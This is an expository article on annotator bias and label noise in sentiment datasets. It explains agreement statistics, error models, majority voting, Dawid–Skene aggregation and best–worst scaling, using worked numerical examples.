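# Annotator bias and label noise in training data for sentiment models

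## What sentiment labels are and how they go wrong

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge how positive or negative a text is. Companies apply it to product reviews and survey answers, and researchers apply it to news and social media posts. A sentiment model takes a text and returns either a category, usually positive, negative or neutral, or a score on a scale. To build one, developers collect texts, give each a label, which is the answer they want the model to give, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The annotator who assigns a label can now be a person or a language model. To test the finished model, developers hold back some labelled texts and count how often it reproduces their labels.

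In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) used 6,381 reviews from Turkish shopping sites, which two annotators had labeled negative, neutral or positive. The researchers fine-tuned several existing language models, including the Turkish model BERTurk, by training them further on four fifths of the reviews. On the remaining 1,274 reviews, the best model matched the annotators' label 83.7% of the time.

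Many users now skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model to classify the sentiment. The instruction can be a single line. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) sent each review to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the following review as either 'positive' or 'negative'" and a request for a one-word reply.

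How well prompting works depends on the model and the data. In the Turkish comparison, the best of the prompted models that answered every review was an open model of moderate size, which reached 77.3%. Stronger commercial models do better. On the Nepali sentences of *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models scored between 88.2 and 89.6 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. They were level with the fine-tuned models, although they had seen no training data. On the low-resource-language data of *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), GPT-5 beat the best fine-tuned model by 62.2 to 53.6.

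Labels are still necessary. GPT-5 scored 62.2 with a few labelled examples in the prompt and 56.8 without them. Developers who want a small, cheap model usually still fine-tune one on labelled data. The scores above also measure agreement with labels that people assigned, so any errors or biases in those labels affect the scores.

In the Turkish study, most of the gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models came from the neutral class. BERTurk identified 61% of the reviews that the annotators had labelled neutral, while the best prompted model identified 31%. When Karakaş and Şimşek left those reviews out, both models scored about 90%. Perhaps the prompted model is worse at recognising neutral reviews. Or perhaps the two annotators had their own way of deciding what counted as neutral, and BERTurk learned it through fine-tuning. Measuring accuracy against the same annotators' labels cannot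 show which explanation is right.

### Where labels come from

Crowdsourcing platforms supply thousands of paid annotators. For the first round of *DynaSent*, a collection of English sentences, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) used 1,978 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept labels from five workers for each sentence. If at least three of the five agreed, their answer became the gold label, the label treated as correct in training and testing. Combining several labels into one is called aggregation. "The price was okay, not too pricey" received three votes for positive, one for neutral and one for mixed, so its gold label was positive. The researchers also dropped workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. This removed a good deal of apparently random clicking, but such a rule would also remove anyone who consistently reads texts differently from the rest.

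A smaller project can train its annotators, or the researchers can label the data themselves. Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) did both with film reviews in *The Rating Game*. Five crowd workers rated each review, and three trained annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated a fifth of the collection. The trained annotators were more consistent with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.75 among the crowd workers.

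Star ratings are free because reviewers have already supplied them, but dataset builders must choose how to convert them into sentiment categories. A widely used collection of IMDB film reviews counts one to four stars out of ten as negative and seven to ten as positive, and leaves out those in between. For Yelp and Amazon reviews, Potts and colleagues counted one or two stars out of five as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. They found that neutral was the weakest class. Three-star reviews include some that express no opinion and others that mix praise with criticism, and a model trained on such labels did far worse on neutral Yelp reviews (an F1 score of 59) than on positive or negative ones (about 90). Star ratings also apply to the whole review, so copying them to individual sentences would mislabel a complaint in a five-star review as positive.

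Some projects take the label from the text itself, treating a smiling emoticon or a hashtag as a sign of what the writer felt. This yields very large collections, but the labels can be wrong because people also use smileys to soften an insult. Borgholt and colleagues write that the choice of label source tends to be "a matter of convenience, rather than theoretical reflection", and that researchers often treat labels from authors and from annotators as interchangeable.

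Language models are the newest source of sentiment labels. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) used a large language model to score 10,889 sentences from 1 to 10, then trained much smaller models to reproduce the scores. On sentences it had not seen, the best smaller model differed from the large model by about 0.84 of a point on average. Measuring how far either model is from human readers would require human annotations. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither human nor machine labels on a fine-grained scheme for evaluative language agreed well enough to train a classifier on. The paper advises checking a language model's labels for every new task.

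### Four things a label can record

A sentiment label is wrong only relative to a target, the quantity it should record. Sentiment projects can choose from at least four targets, and the correct label for a text can depend on the choice. Take an invented hotel review: "Wonderful hotel. The fire alarm went off at three, four and five, so I never missed a sunrise." Suppose the guest enjoyed the stay, gave the hotel four stars out of five, and mentioned the alarm because it made a good joke. One reader, who never travels, is indifferent to the review, while most readers laugh at the joke and decide not to stay there. If the options are positive, negative, neutral and mixed, each of the four targets has a different correct label.

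| Target | Question the label answers | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The author's attitude | What did the guest think of the hotel? | Positive |
| The attitude the text expresses | What opinion do these words convey? | Negative |
| One reader's reaction | How does the review strike this person? | Neutral |
| The average reader's reaction | How does the review strike readers in general? | Mixed |

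Sarcasm is often hard to label. Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, points out that a mocking writer may be enjoying the mockery, and so be in a pleasant state of mind while expressing a hostile attitude. Plain news can be hard to label too. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible but doesn't show how the writer feels. Annotators who are told only to choose "positive, negative or neutral" have to decide for themselves how to label such cases, and their labels differ.

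Mohammad offers two questionnaires as a remedy. The short one asks what kind of language the speaker is using, includes a separate option for sarcasm, and tells annotators to pick the answer most people would agree with. The long one asks separately about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the main thing under discussion, and most people's view of that thing. It collects more information, but Mohammad expects crowd workers to have trouble telling the questions apart.

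A few research datasets label the writer's and reader's perspectives separately. *EmoBank* (2022) has one set of emotion labels for the writer of each sentence and another for the reader. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked people who had written 7,200 social media posts what they had felt about an event and what emotion they had put into the post, then asked readers of 1,440 of the posts to infer the answers. Most sentiment datasets don't separate the two perspectives. A star rating records the writer's attitude, while a crowd worker's label records how someone who can't see the stars interprets the text. Potts and colleagues trained their first model on both kinds of label as if they measured the same thing.

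### Slips, biases and shared errors

Once a project has defined its target, any difference between the recorded label and that target is label noise. Much of this noise is systematic rather than random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides label noise into three components and models each as a separate error term.

A random slip is a passing mistake. In one illustration, an annotator checking factual claims accepts on the first pass that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and rejects the same claim on the second. Tiredness or distraction is enough to explain the change.

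Annotator bias is one person's stable tendency to label differently from the target. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone without medical knowledge who is shown the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures twice, and rejects it both times. A comparable annotator of reviews would read every mention of price as a complaint.

A shared error is a mistake that most annotators make on the same text. Suppose five crowd workers are asked to label the attitude the hotel review expresses, and all five skim it for keywords. Each sees "wonderful" and ticks positive. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten members of annotation teams, some of whom described this shortcut of labelling sentiment by keyword instead of reading carefully.

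Adding annotators reduces some of these errors. Slips tend to cancel out when several people label each text. One person's bias has less effect if the others have different habits, but it isn't reduced at all if that person labels everything. Averaging doesn't remove the shared error, because a sixth worker who skims for keywords will also label the text positive.

The right repair therefore depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish three causes: annotators who do not follow the instructions, instructions that leave a case open, and texts that lack the necessary information. Retraining helps with careless annotators, and better wording helps with vague instructions. Neither would help anyone guess the hotel guest's four stars, because the review does not contain that information. Harvey and colleagues also include answers that depend on the annotator's own values, and annotators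 who are unsuited to the task, such as a language model filling in for people in a study of human preferences. Teams do confuse these causes, and Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators, and so not paying them, when the task was more likely at fault.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

A good label needs to be both reliable and valid. In measurement theory, reliability is how closely a repeated measurement reproduces the first, and validity is how well a measurement captures its target. If five annotators skim a negative text for keywords and all label it positive, their labels are reliable but not valid.

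Repeating a label can mean asking the same annotator again on another day or asking a different annotator to label the same text. Research teams almost never report doing the first. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such checks reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research. Teams instead report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same label.

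The raw percentage flatters annotators, because two people who both say "positive" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

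Suppose two annotators label 100 reviews as positive or negative, and each calls 70 positive. They both call 60 reviews positive and 20 negative, so they agree on 80, and the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.80. If they had labeled at random in the same proportions, both would say "positive" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the reviews and "negative" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. By a common convention that counts as moderate agreement, though James notes that no such threshold is universally accepted.

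Kappa depends heavily on the mix of labels. With the same 80 agreements, it would be 0.60 if each annotator called half the reviews positive, and −0.11 if each called 90 of them positive. The same effect appears in real data. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. On one task they agreed 90% of the time and alpha was 0.37, because few of the texts belonged to the category in question. On another they agreed 88% of the time and alpha was 0.73.

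Neither coefficient uses the target in its calculation. High agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently, but James warns that it can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Any two people who followed a rule such as "label every review that contains the word 'wonderful' as positive" would have a kappa of 1. Agreement also doesn't show that a different group would give the same labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes two human panels that rated the same items. Both panels were reliable, at 0.79 and 0.83, yet an automatic judge that seemed strongly validated against one panel was uncorrelated with the other. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers agreed more with one another than with the people who wrote the posts.

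Agreement between people and language models needs the same care. Nakamura and colleagues ran 13 language models on their texts and found that all but the oldest agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other most often on the texts that divided the coders. The authors reasonably conclude that a human label should not automatically be preferred when a model disagrees with it. But a model that matches human readings this closely may also repeat mistakes that people share, and agreement figures would not reveal them. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) addresses this by testing every model's agreement with human labels and, separately, the economic validity of the resulting sentiment measures. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.5 matched 93.6% of the labels in Financial PhraseBank, a standard test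 set.

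## What statistical theory says can be removed from labels

A slip, a personal bias and a shared error can all put the same wrong label on a text, but they respond differently when a project collects more labels. Chew and colleagues show why by writing each label as a sum. For annotator i, labelling text j on occasion t,

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true value of the text. The shared error is the item-level error βⱼ, which depends only on the text. Annotator bias is the stable tendency ρᵢ, which is the same on every text, and a random slip is the momentary noise σᵢⱼₜ.

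This sum suits numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10. For categories, Chew and colleagues apply it to a hidden quantity that sets the probability of a correct label. A difficult text lowers that probability for every annotator, and a careless annotator has a lower probability on every text.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose n annotators each rate text j once. The mean of their ratings is

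μⱼ + βⱼ + (mean of the ρᵢ) + (mean of the σᵢⱼₜ)

If the annotators' tendencies are unrelated and centre on zero, the last two terms shrink as n grows. Their combined variance is the sum of the variances of ρ and σ, divided by n. If each has a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, together they shift one person's rating by about 1.4 points, the mean of five ratings by about 0.6, and the mean of 25 by about 0.3. Averaging does not reduce the item-level error, because it is the same in every rating.

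Suppose the attitude expressed in the hotel review about the fire alarm deserves a 3, but the word "wonderful" raises every reader's rating by two points. Hiring more annotators brings the mean closer to 5. A lukewarm review with a true value of 5 and no shared error would produce the same ratings. The two reviews can't be distinguished from their labels alone, because the labels depend on μⱼ and βⱼ only through their sum. Separating μⱼ from βⱼ requires outside information, such as the reviewer's own account.

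Averaging also preserves any bias that the whole pool of annotators shares. If they rate half a point too high as a group, collecting more labels from them will not correct the error.

### Subtracting an annotator's own mean

A project that can afford only one label per text cannot average labels, but it can still correct for annotators who rate consistently high or low. It subtracts each annotator's mean rating from each of their ratings, then adds back the overall mean.

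Suppose Dana and Eli each rate 500 hotel reviews, and Dana's ratings average 6.8 while Eli's average 5.8. Each mean depends on both the annotator's tendency to rate high or low and the reviews that person received. If the project assigned the reviews at random, the two batches should be nearly alike. With ratings that vary by about two points from review to review, chance would typically produce a gap of only 0.13. Nearly all of the one-point gap must then come from how Dana and Eli rate, and subtracting each annotator's mean removes it.

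Without random assignment, the subtraction can remove real differences in sentiment. If Dana rated reviews of luxury hotels and Eli rated reviews of hostels, the guests may really have liked the hotels more, and the "corrected" ratings would hide it. Chew and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own model, whose components can become confounded when few annotators label the same texts.

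This situation arose in a real dataset. For *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*, Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues collected 10,439 sentences about organic food from the question-and-answer site Quora. They split most of them into ten non-overlapping batches of about 1,000, one for each annotator, so an annotator with many negative labels might be harsh or might have drawn a batch full of complaints. All ten annotators also labeled a separate set of 300 sentences, on which kappa was 0.51. A shared set like this lets researchers compare annotators directly on identical texts, however they divide the rest.

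Even when reviews are randomly assigned to annotators, subtracting each annotator's mean rating corrects only a constant offset from the rest of the pool. It doesn't correct for an annotator who avoids the ends of the scale, or one who is harsh only when a review mentions price.

### When a majority vote helps and when it hurts

Most sentiment labels are categories, so projects usually take a majority vote instead of a mean. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

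Suppose five independent annotators choose between positive and negative, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of possible sets of three correct annotators, and the 5 is the number of possible sets of four. The vote raises accuracy from 70% to 84%.

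Now suppose the texts are sarcastic, and each annotator is right only 40% of the time:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

Here the vote lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, and adding annotators makes it worse.

| Annotators per text | Majority right, plain texts | Majority right, sarcastic texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

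If one text in ten is sarcastic, a single annotator is right 67% of the time overall. Adding more annotators would raise the crowd's accuracy towards 90% but no further, because the crowd would label almost every sarcastic text wrongly. This limit cannot be predicted from the 67% figure alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, that voters' errors are independent and that the typical voter is right more often than wrong. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they see the same misleading evidence. Their errors become independent only if the analysis treats each kind of evidence separately. But the typical voter will then be wrong more often than right on some kinds of evidence, so the two conditions rarely hold at once.

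### The Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. A project could weight annotators by accuracy, but measuring accuracy directly requires the true labels, which the project is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the true labels together. They were working on errors in patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

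The method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person uses each label for texts of each true class. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the procedure for crowdsourced labels such as sentiment:

1. Take the majority vote on each text as a provisional true label.
2. Using those labels, calculate how common each class is and fill in each annotator's confusion matrix.
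3. For each text and each possible class, multiply the frequency of the class by the probability, from the matrices, that each annotator would give the label they gave. Divide by the total over all classes to get the probability of each class.
4. Return to step 2, counting each text fractionally according to those probabilities, and continue until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo label 20 reviews.

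| Number of reviews | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 4 | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| 4 | negative | negative | positive | negative |
| 2 | negative | positive | positive | positive |

The majority vote labels ten reviews positive and ten negative. Judged by those labels, Ann called 80% of the positive reviews positive and made no mistakes on the negative ones. Ben and Cleo made no mistakes on the positive reviews, but each called 40% of the negative ones positive.

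Only the two reviews in the last row are now in doubt. For each of them, the calculation in step 3 is:

- Positive: 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.10
- Negative: 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

The probability that such a review is positive is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. In the next round, each of the two reviews counts as 0.56 of a positive review and 0.44 of a negative one. This raises Ann's estimated accuracy and lowers Ben's and Cleo's, so the probability falls to 0.34, then 0.21, then 0.14, and continues towards zero. The final estimate is that eight reviews are positive and twelve are negative, that Ann made no mistakes, and that Ben and Cleo each called half of the negative reviews positive.

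The method overruled the majority, which is sensible because a "positive" from Ben or Cleo is weak evidence, even when both give it. On eight other reviews, one of them chose "positive" and both of the other annotators disagreed.

On a standard sentiment dataset of 4,968 texts with up to five crowd labels each, Sinha and colleagues found that the method matched the reference labels about 91% of the time. Their faster version, which assigns each text one definite label in every round, reached about the same accuracy in four rounds instead of 26. Across seven datasets, most of them not about sentiment, it usually beat majority voting clearly but did slightly worse on one.

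#### Why the labels can be swapped

Swapping the two classes gives a second solution for the 20 reviews, in which the eight reviews are negative, the twelve are positive, and the confusion matrices change to match. Ann is now always wrong, and Ben and Cleo label every negative review and half of the positive ones as positive. The observed labels have exactly the same probability under both solutions, so collecting more labels of the same kind would never show which is correct. With three sentiment classes there would be six equivalent solutions. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) states that, in general, models of this family are not identifiable without further constraints, meaning that the data alone cannot determine their parameters.

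The assumption that annotators do better than chance rules out the mirror image. Starting from the majority vote makes this assumption implicitly. The user's guide for the statistical software Stan, in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, builds it into the prior for each annotator, which for two classes favours the correct label over the wrong one by five to one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) imposes it strictly, by requiring each annotator's accuracy on positive items and accuracy on negative items to add up to more than 100%, the average total for someone labelling at random.

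The assumption is reasonable for most annotation projects, but it can be false. If a collection contained only sarcastic texts that each annotator got right 40% of the time, all three approaches would favour the wrong solution. Han and colleagues describe the case in which most annotators are worse than chance as an open problem.

#### What happens when annotators make the same mistakes

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method's key assumption is that annotators' answers are independent given the true label. Sinha and colleagues defend it by arguing that crowd workers usually don't know each other, live far apart and can't see one another's answers. That rules out copying, but the same word can still mislead two strangers.

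The 20 reviews show how much depends on this. Suppose the final estimate was correct, so that Ben and Cleo each mislabelled six negative reviews. Only two of those mistakes fell on the same reviews. Now suppose that both of them skim for the word "wonderful", and all six mistakes coincide. The labels become:

| Number of reviews | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
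| 6 | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 6 | negative | positive | positive | positive |

Each annotator is as accurate as before, but the majority vote now makes 14 reviews positive. Measured against that vote, Ben and Cleo make no mistakes and Ann makes six. Step 3 gives the disputed reviews a probability of 1 of being positive, and the procedure stops. It ends with six wrong labels, with no uncertainty attached to them, and rates the only accurate annotator as the worst. Real data are seldom so extreme, but the Stan forum post *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation* warns more generally that raters tend to make correlated mistakes, which makes the method's probabilities overconfident.

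*Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) explicitly states a related assumption, that an annotator's error rate is the same for every item in a class. A sarcastic complaint and a plain one are both negative, so under this assumption Ann is equally likely to mislabel either one.

Han and colleagues tested whether real votes match the model's predictions. They fitted the model to the votes of five dentists who had each checked about 4,000 dental X-rays for early decay, then used it to simulate new votes. The simulations contained too many split decisions, because the real dentists agreed more often than independent judges with those error rates would. Only models that gave each X-ray its own difficulty passed the checks. On a second dataset, in which crowd workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, none of the 18 models reproduced the votes on each item well.

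The sentiment results of Sinha and colleagues may reflect the same problem. Their fast version scored 88.4% with three annotators per text and 90.7% with five. If annotators were equally good and their errors independent, the score with five should have been about 93%. Texts that are hard for everybody would produce such a shortfall.

Adding a difficulty term improves the fit, but it can't recover the correct labels for the sarcastic texts. A negative text that most annotators misread gets the same votes as an ordinary positive text that a couple of careless annotators mislabelled. The label the model infers therefore depends on its prior assumptions, which favour the ordinary positive text.

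### Datasets with one label per text

Dawid–Skene needs several labels for each text. With only one, the provisional true label is whatever the annotator wrote. Every annotator then appears perfect, and the estimates stay the same in later rounds.

Hagerer and colleagues can compare annotators who never saw the same sentence, because their model uses the words of the text as well as the labels, and the annotators' sentences have many words in common. The first part of their neural network estimates the probability of each true class from the text. The second part is a set of matrices, one per annotator, that turn those probabilities into a prediction of the label that annotator will give. Suppose the first part estimates that a sentence is 80% likely to be positive, and an annotator calls 90% of positive sentences positive but also 30% of negative ones. The predicted chance of a "positive"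 label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Training adjusts both parts until the predictions fit the actual labels.

The researchers found that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, distorts the matrices, and that removing the logarithm from its formula fixes this. They tested the change on 11,900 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, treating male and female reviewers as two "annotators" and their star ratings as the labels. They replaced 80% of the men's labels with random ones, which made about 40% of the men's labels wrong. With the new objective, the estimated error rates were 40% for the men and a little under 10% for the women, both very close to the actual mismatch between the labels and the network's own classification. With the standard objective, the estimates were 45% and about 22%.

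They then measured how well the models classified new texts from three datasets: the hotel reviews, the organic food sentences and a set of 100 news headlines.

| Dataset | Labels per text | Accuracy ignoring annotators | With annotator matrices, standard objective | With annotator matrices, no logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 1 | 88.9% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Organic food | 1 | 45.8% | 47.8% | 50.5% |
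| News headlines | 10 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Modelling the annotators helped most where they were least consistent. The result on headlines is shaky because the test set had only 100 samples. On those headlines, Dawid–Skene aggregation before training gave 54%, slightly worse than ignoring the annotators. The gain on organic food is more useful evidence, although 50.5% is low for a task where always answering "neutral" would score about 39%.

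As in the Turkish study, the same annotators labeled both the training and test sentences about organic food, so a higher score does not show that the network came closer to the target. If all ten annotators labeled sarcastic praise as positive, the network would learn to do the same, and their matrices would not reveal the error.

### One true label or several

Everything so far assumes that each text has one correct label. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which annotators can reasonably differ. They replace the single true value μⱼ with a separate one for each annotator:

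μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is the stable difference between annotator i's interpretation of text j and the shared one. The other errors remain, because people can also fail to apply their own standards. Two of the paper's examples about offensive language illustrate this distinction. In one, an annotator consistently finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another consistently doesn't. They have different thresholds, and neither has made a mistake. In the other, "Whatever you say, boss", both annotators believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it, so that person's label is wrong by their own standard.

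#### A label for each group

Separate true labels for each annotator are hard to estimate when each person labels only a few texts. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead infers one label per text for each group of annotators, such as an age group. Its model assumes that annotators give their own group's true label unless they are "spamming", which here means giving any answer without regard to the text. The model estimates both the groups' labels and how often each annotator spams.

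A simulation tested NUTMEG with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. It varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how much spam there was. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three other standard methods recovered the majority's labels well, but they became less accurate on the minority's labels as disagreement between the groups increased. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. It also estimated annotators' competence more accurately, with a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model of the same type without groups.

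These simulations followed NUTMEG's own assumptions about annotators, so they show that the method works when those assumptions hold. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's labels, but with a minority of 10%, even 15 would not have been enough. Random assignment is part of the difficulty because, when one annotator in ten belongs to the minority, about a fifth of items with 15 labels will have none from that group. Recruiting more people from the small group would help more than collecting more labels from everyone.

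Ivey and colleagues then trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. They measured how closely each classifier's predictions matched the spread of labels within each group, using annotators left out of training. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better results than majority votes, MACE or the unaggregated labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that disagreement about offensiveness had little to do with annotators' demographic group.

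NUTMEG treats a consistent difference between groups as a difference in their true labels. It would therefore also treat a mistake that most members of one group make as that group's true label. Whether a group difference is an error depends on what the labels are meant to measure.

#### Testing which assumption fits

Chew and colleagues propose a test for whether each text has one correct label or several. Annotators label the texts and also judge one another's labels. A statistical model then estimates the chance that a judge accepts a label, and divides the variation in that chance among four sources: the text, the person who gave the label, the judge, and the pairing of the two people. If nearly all the variation comes from some texts being difficult for everyone, it is reasonable to assume a single correct label. If it comes mostly from individuals, and certain pairs reliably accept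 each other's labels, several correct labels are more plausible.

They tried the test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and not on sentiment. Four annotators had labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The variation in their judgements divided as follows:

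| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Text | 0.94 |
| Pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several truths describe these data better than one, but the figures only partly support this. They describe the clearest sign of several truths as variance for labellers and pairings that far exceeds the variance for texts. Here the variance for texts is four times that for pairings, and the labellers hardly differ. The variance is largest for the judges, but this could simply mean that some were stricter than others, which can happen even when everyone agrees on the right answer. With only four people, the estimates for individuals are also imprecise. A mixture of the two situations seems a safer reading.

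In two further analyses of the same data, whether texts or annotators differed more in their errors depended on how an error was defined. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, texts differed more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, annotators differed more, with a standard deviation of 1.19 compared with 0.05 for texts. Ambiguous texts, those with more than one label that the annotators accepted as valid, had nine times the odds of an error under the consensus definition. Under the other definition, their odds were about a third lower than those of other texts. Annotators departed from the consensus on these texts and still thought they had been right two months later.

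The paper also reports momentary noise, but the evidence for it is thin. Estimating it requires repeated measurements, but the two used in the model were two ways of scoring the same label, and nobody had labelled the texts a second time.

A sentiment project could run the same test if its annotators explained their labels and later judged each other's. But Chew and colleagues point out that two people may keep accepting each other's labels because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences. Two sentiment annotators who labelled by keyword would produce the same pattern, and the test would wrongly count their shared mistake as a shared point of view.

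## Experiments on the design of the annotation task

Averaging, voting and Dawid–Skene process labels after a project has collected them, but a project can also change what annotators see and what it asks them to do. To test such a change, researchers usually give different versions of a task to comparable groups of annotators and compare the labels. Some of the most careful experiments concern hate speech or political slant instead of sentiment, so their effect sizes may not apply to product reviews.

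### Rating one item or comparing four

Two annotators who feel the same about the word "good" may still rate it differently on a nine-point scale, one giving it a 7 and the other an 8. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared this kind of rating with best–worst scaling, in which annotators pick the most positive and most negative items from a small set.

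Crowd workers scored 3,207 English terms using both a rating scale and best–worst scaling. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases containing a negator such as "never", a modal verb such as "might" or an adverb of degree such as "very". For the rating scale, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For best–worst scaling, the researchers placed each term in eight different sets of four terms, and ten workers judged each set. Each method therefore used about 64,000 annotations, counting each worker's judgement of a set as one annotation.

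In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) use the words "mold", "love", "soup" and "phone" to show how much two choices reveal about four items. An annotator who picks "love" as the most pleasant and "mold" as the least has ordered five of the six possible pairs, all but "soup" and "phone".

Kiritchenko and Mohammad turned the choices into scores with a simple count:

score = (times chosen as most positive − times chosen as most negative) / times judged

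Each term received 80 judgements, ten for each of its eight sets. If workers chose a term as most positive 30 times and as most negative twice, its score would be (30 − 2) / 80, or 0.35. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the annotations in half, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

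| Terms | Number | Best–worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The choice between a rating scale and best–worst scaling hardly matters for single words, but it matters a great deal for positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong". On the rating scale, two halves of the same crowd produced almost unrelated rankings of these 83 phrases. This is partly because the phrases probably lie close together on the scale, so small errors are enough to reorder them. Agreement was much higher for all negated phrases taken together. But the same difficulty applies to best–worst scaling, where agreement between the halves still reached 0.79 for the 83 phrases.

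Individual workers were also inconsistent when they used the rating scale. Workers rated 180 of the terms twice, minutes or days apart, and 37% of the second ratings differed from the first. The average change was 1.27 points, and changes became more common as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked consistency over time only for the rating scale, so this result does not show how often workers would have changed their best–worst choices.

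#### Why comparing cancels some biases and keeps others

Suppose an annotator perceives the sentiment of a review as x but writes down a + bx, where a is the annotator's offset and b, which is positive, is how much the annotator stretches or compresses the scale. For example, two annotators, Dana and Eli, both perceive four reviews as 8, 6, 5 and 2. Dana rates everything one point high and writes 9, 7, 6 and 3. Eli avoids the ends of the scale, with an a of 2.5 and a b of 0.5, and writes 6.5, 5.5, 5 and 3.5. Their ratings of the first review differ by 2.5 points, but both would pick it as the most positive of the four and the last as the most negative, because neither an offset nor a stretch changes the order.

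Choosing within a set therefore corrects more than subtracting each annotator's mean. It also works without random assignment, because an annotator's offset cancels within a set of four no matter which reviews the set contains.

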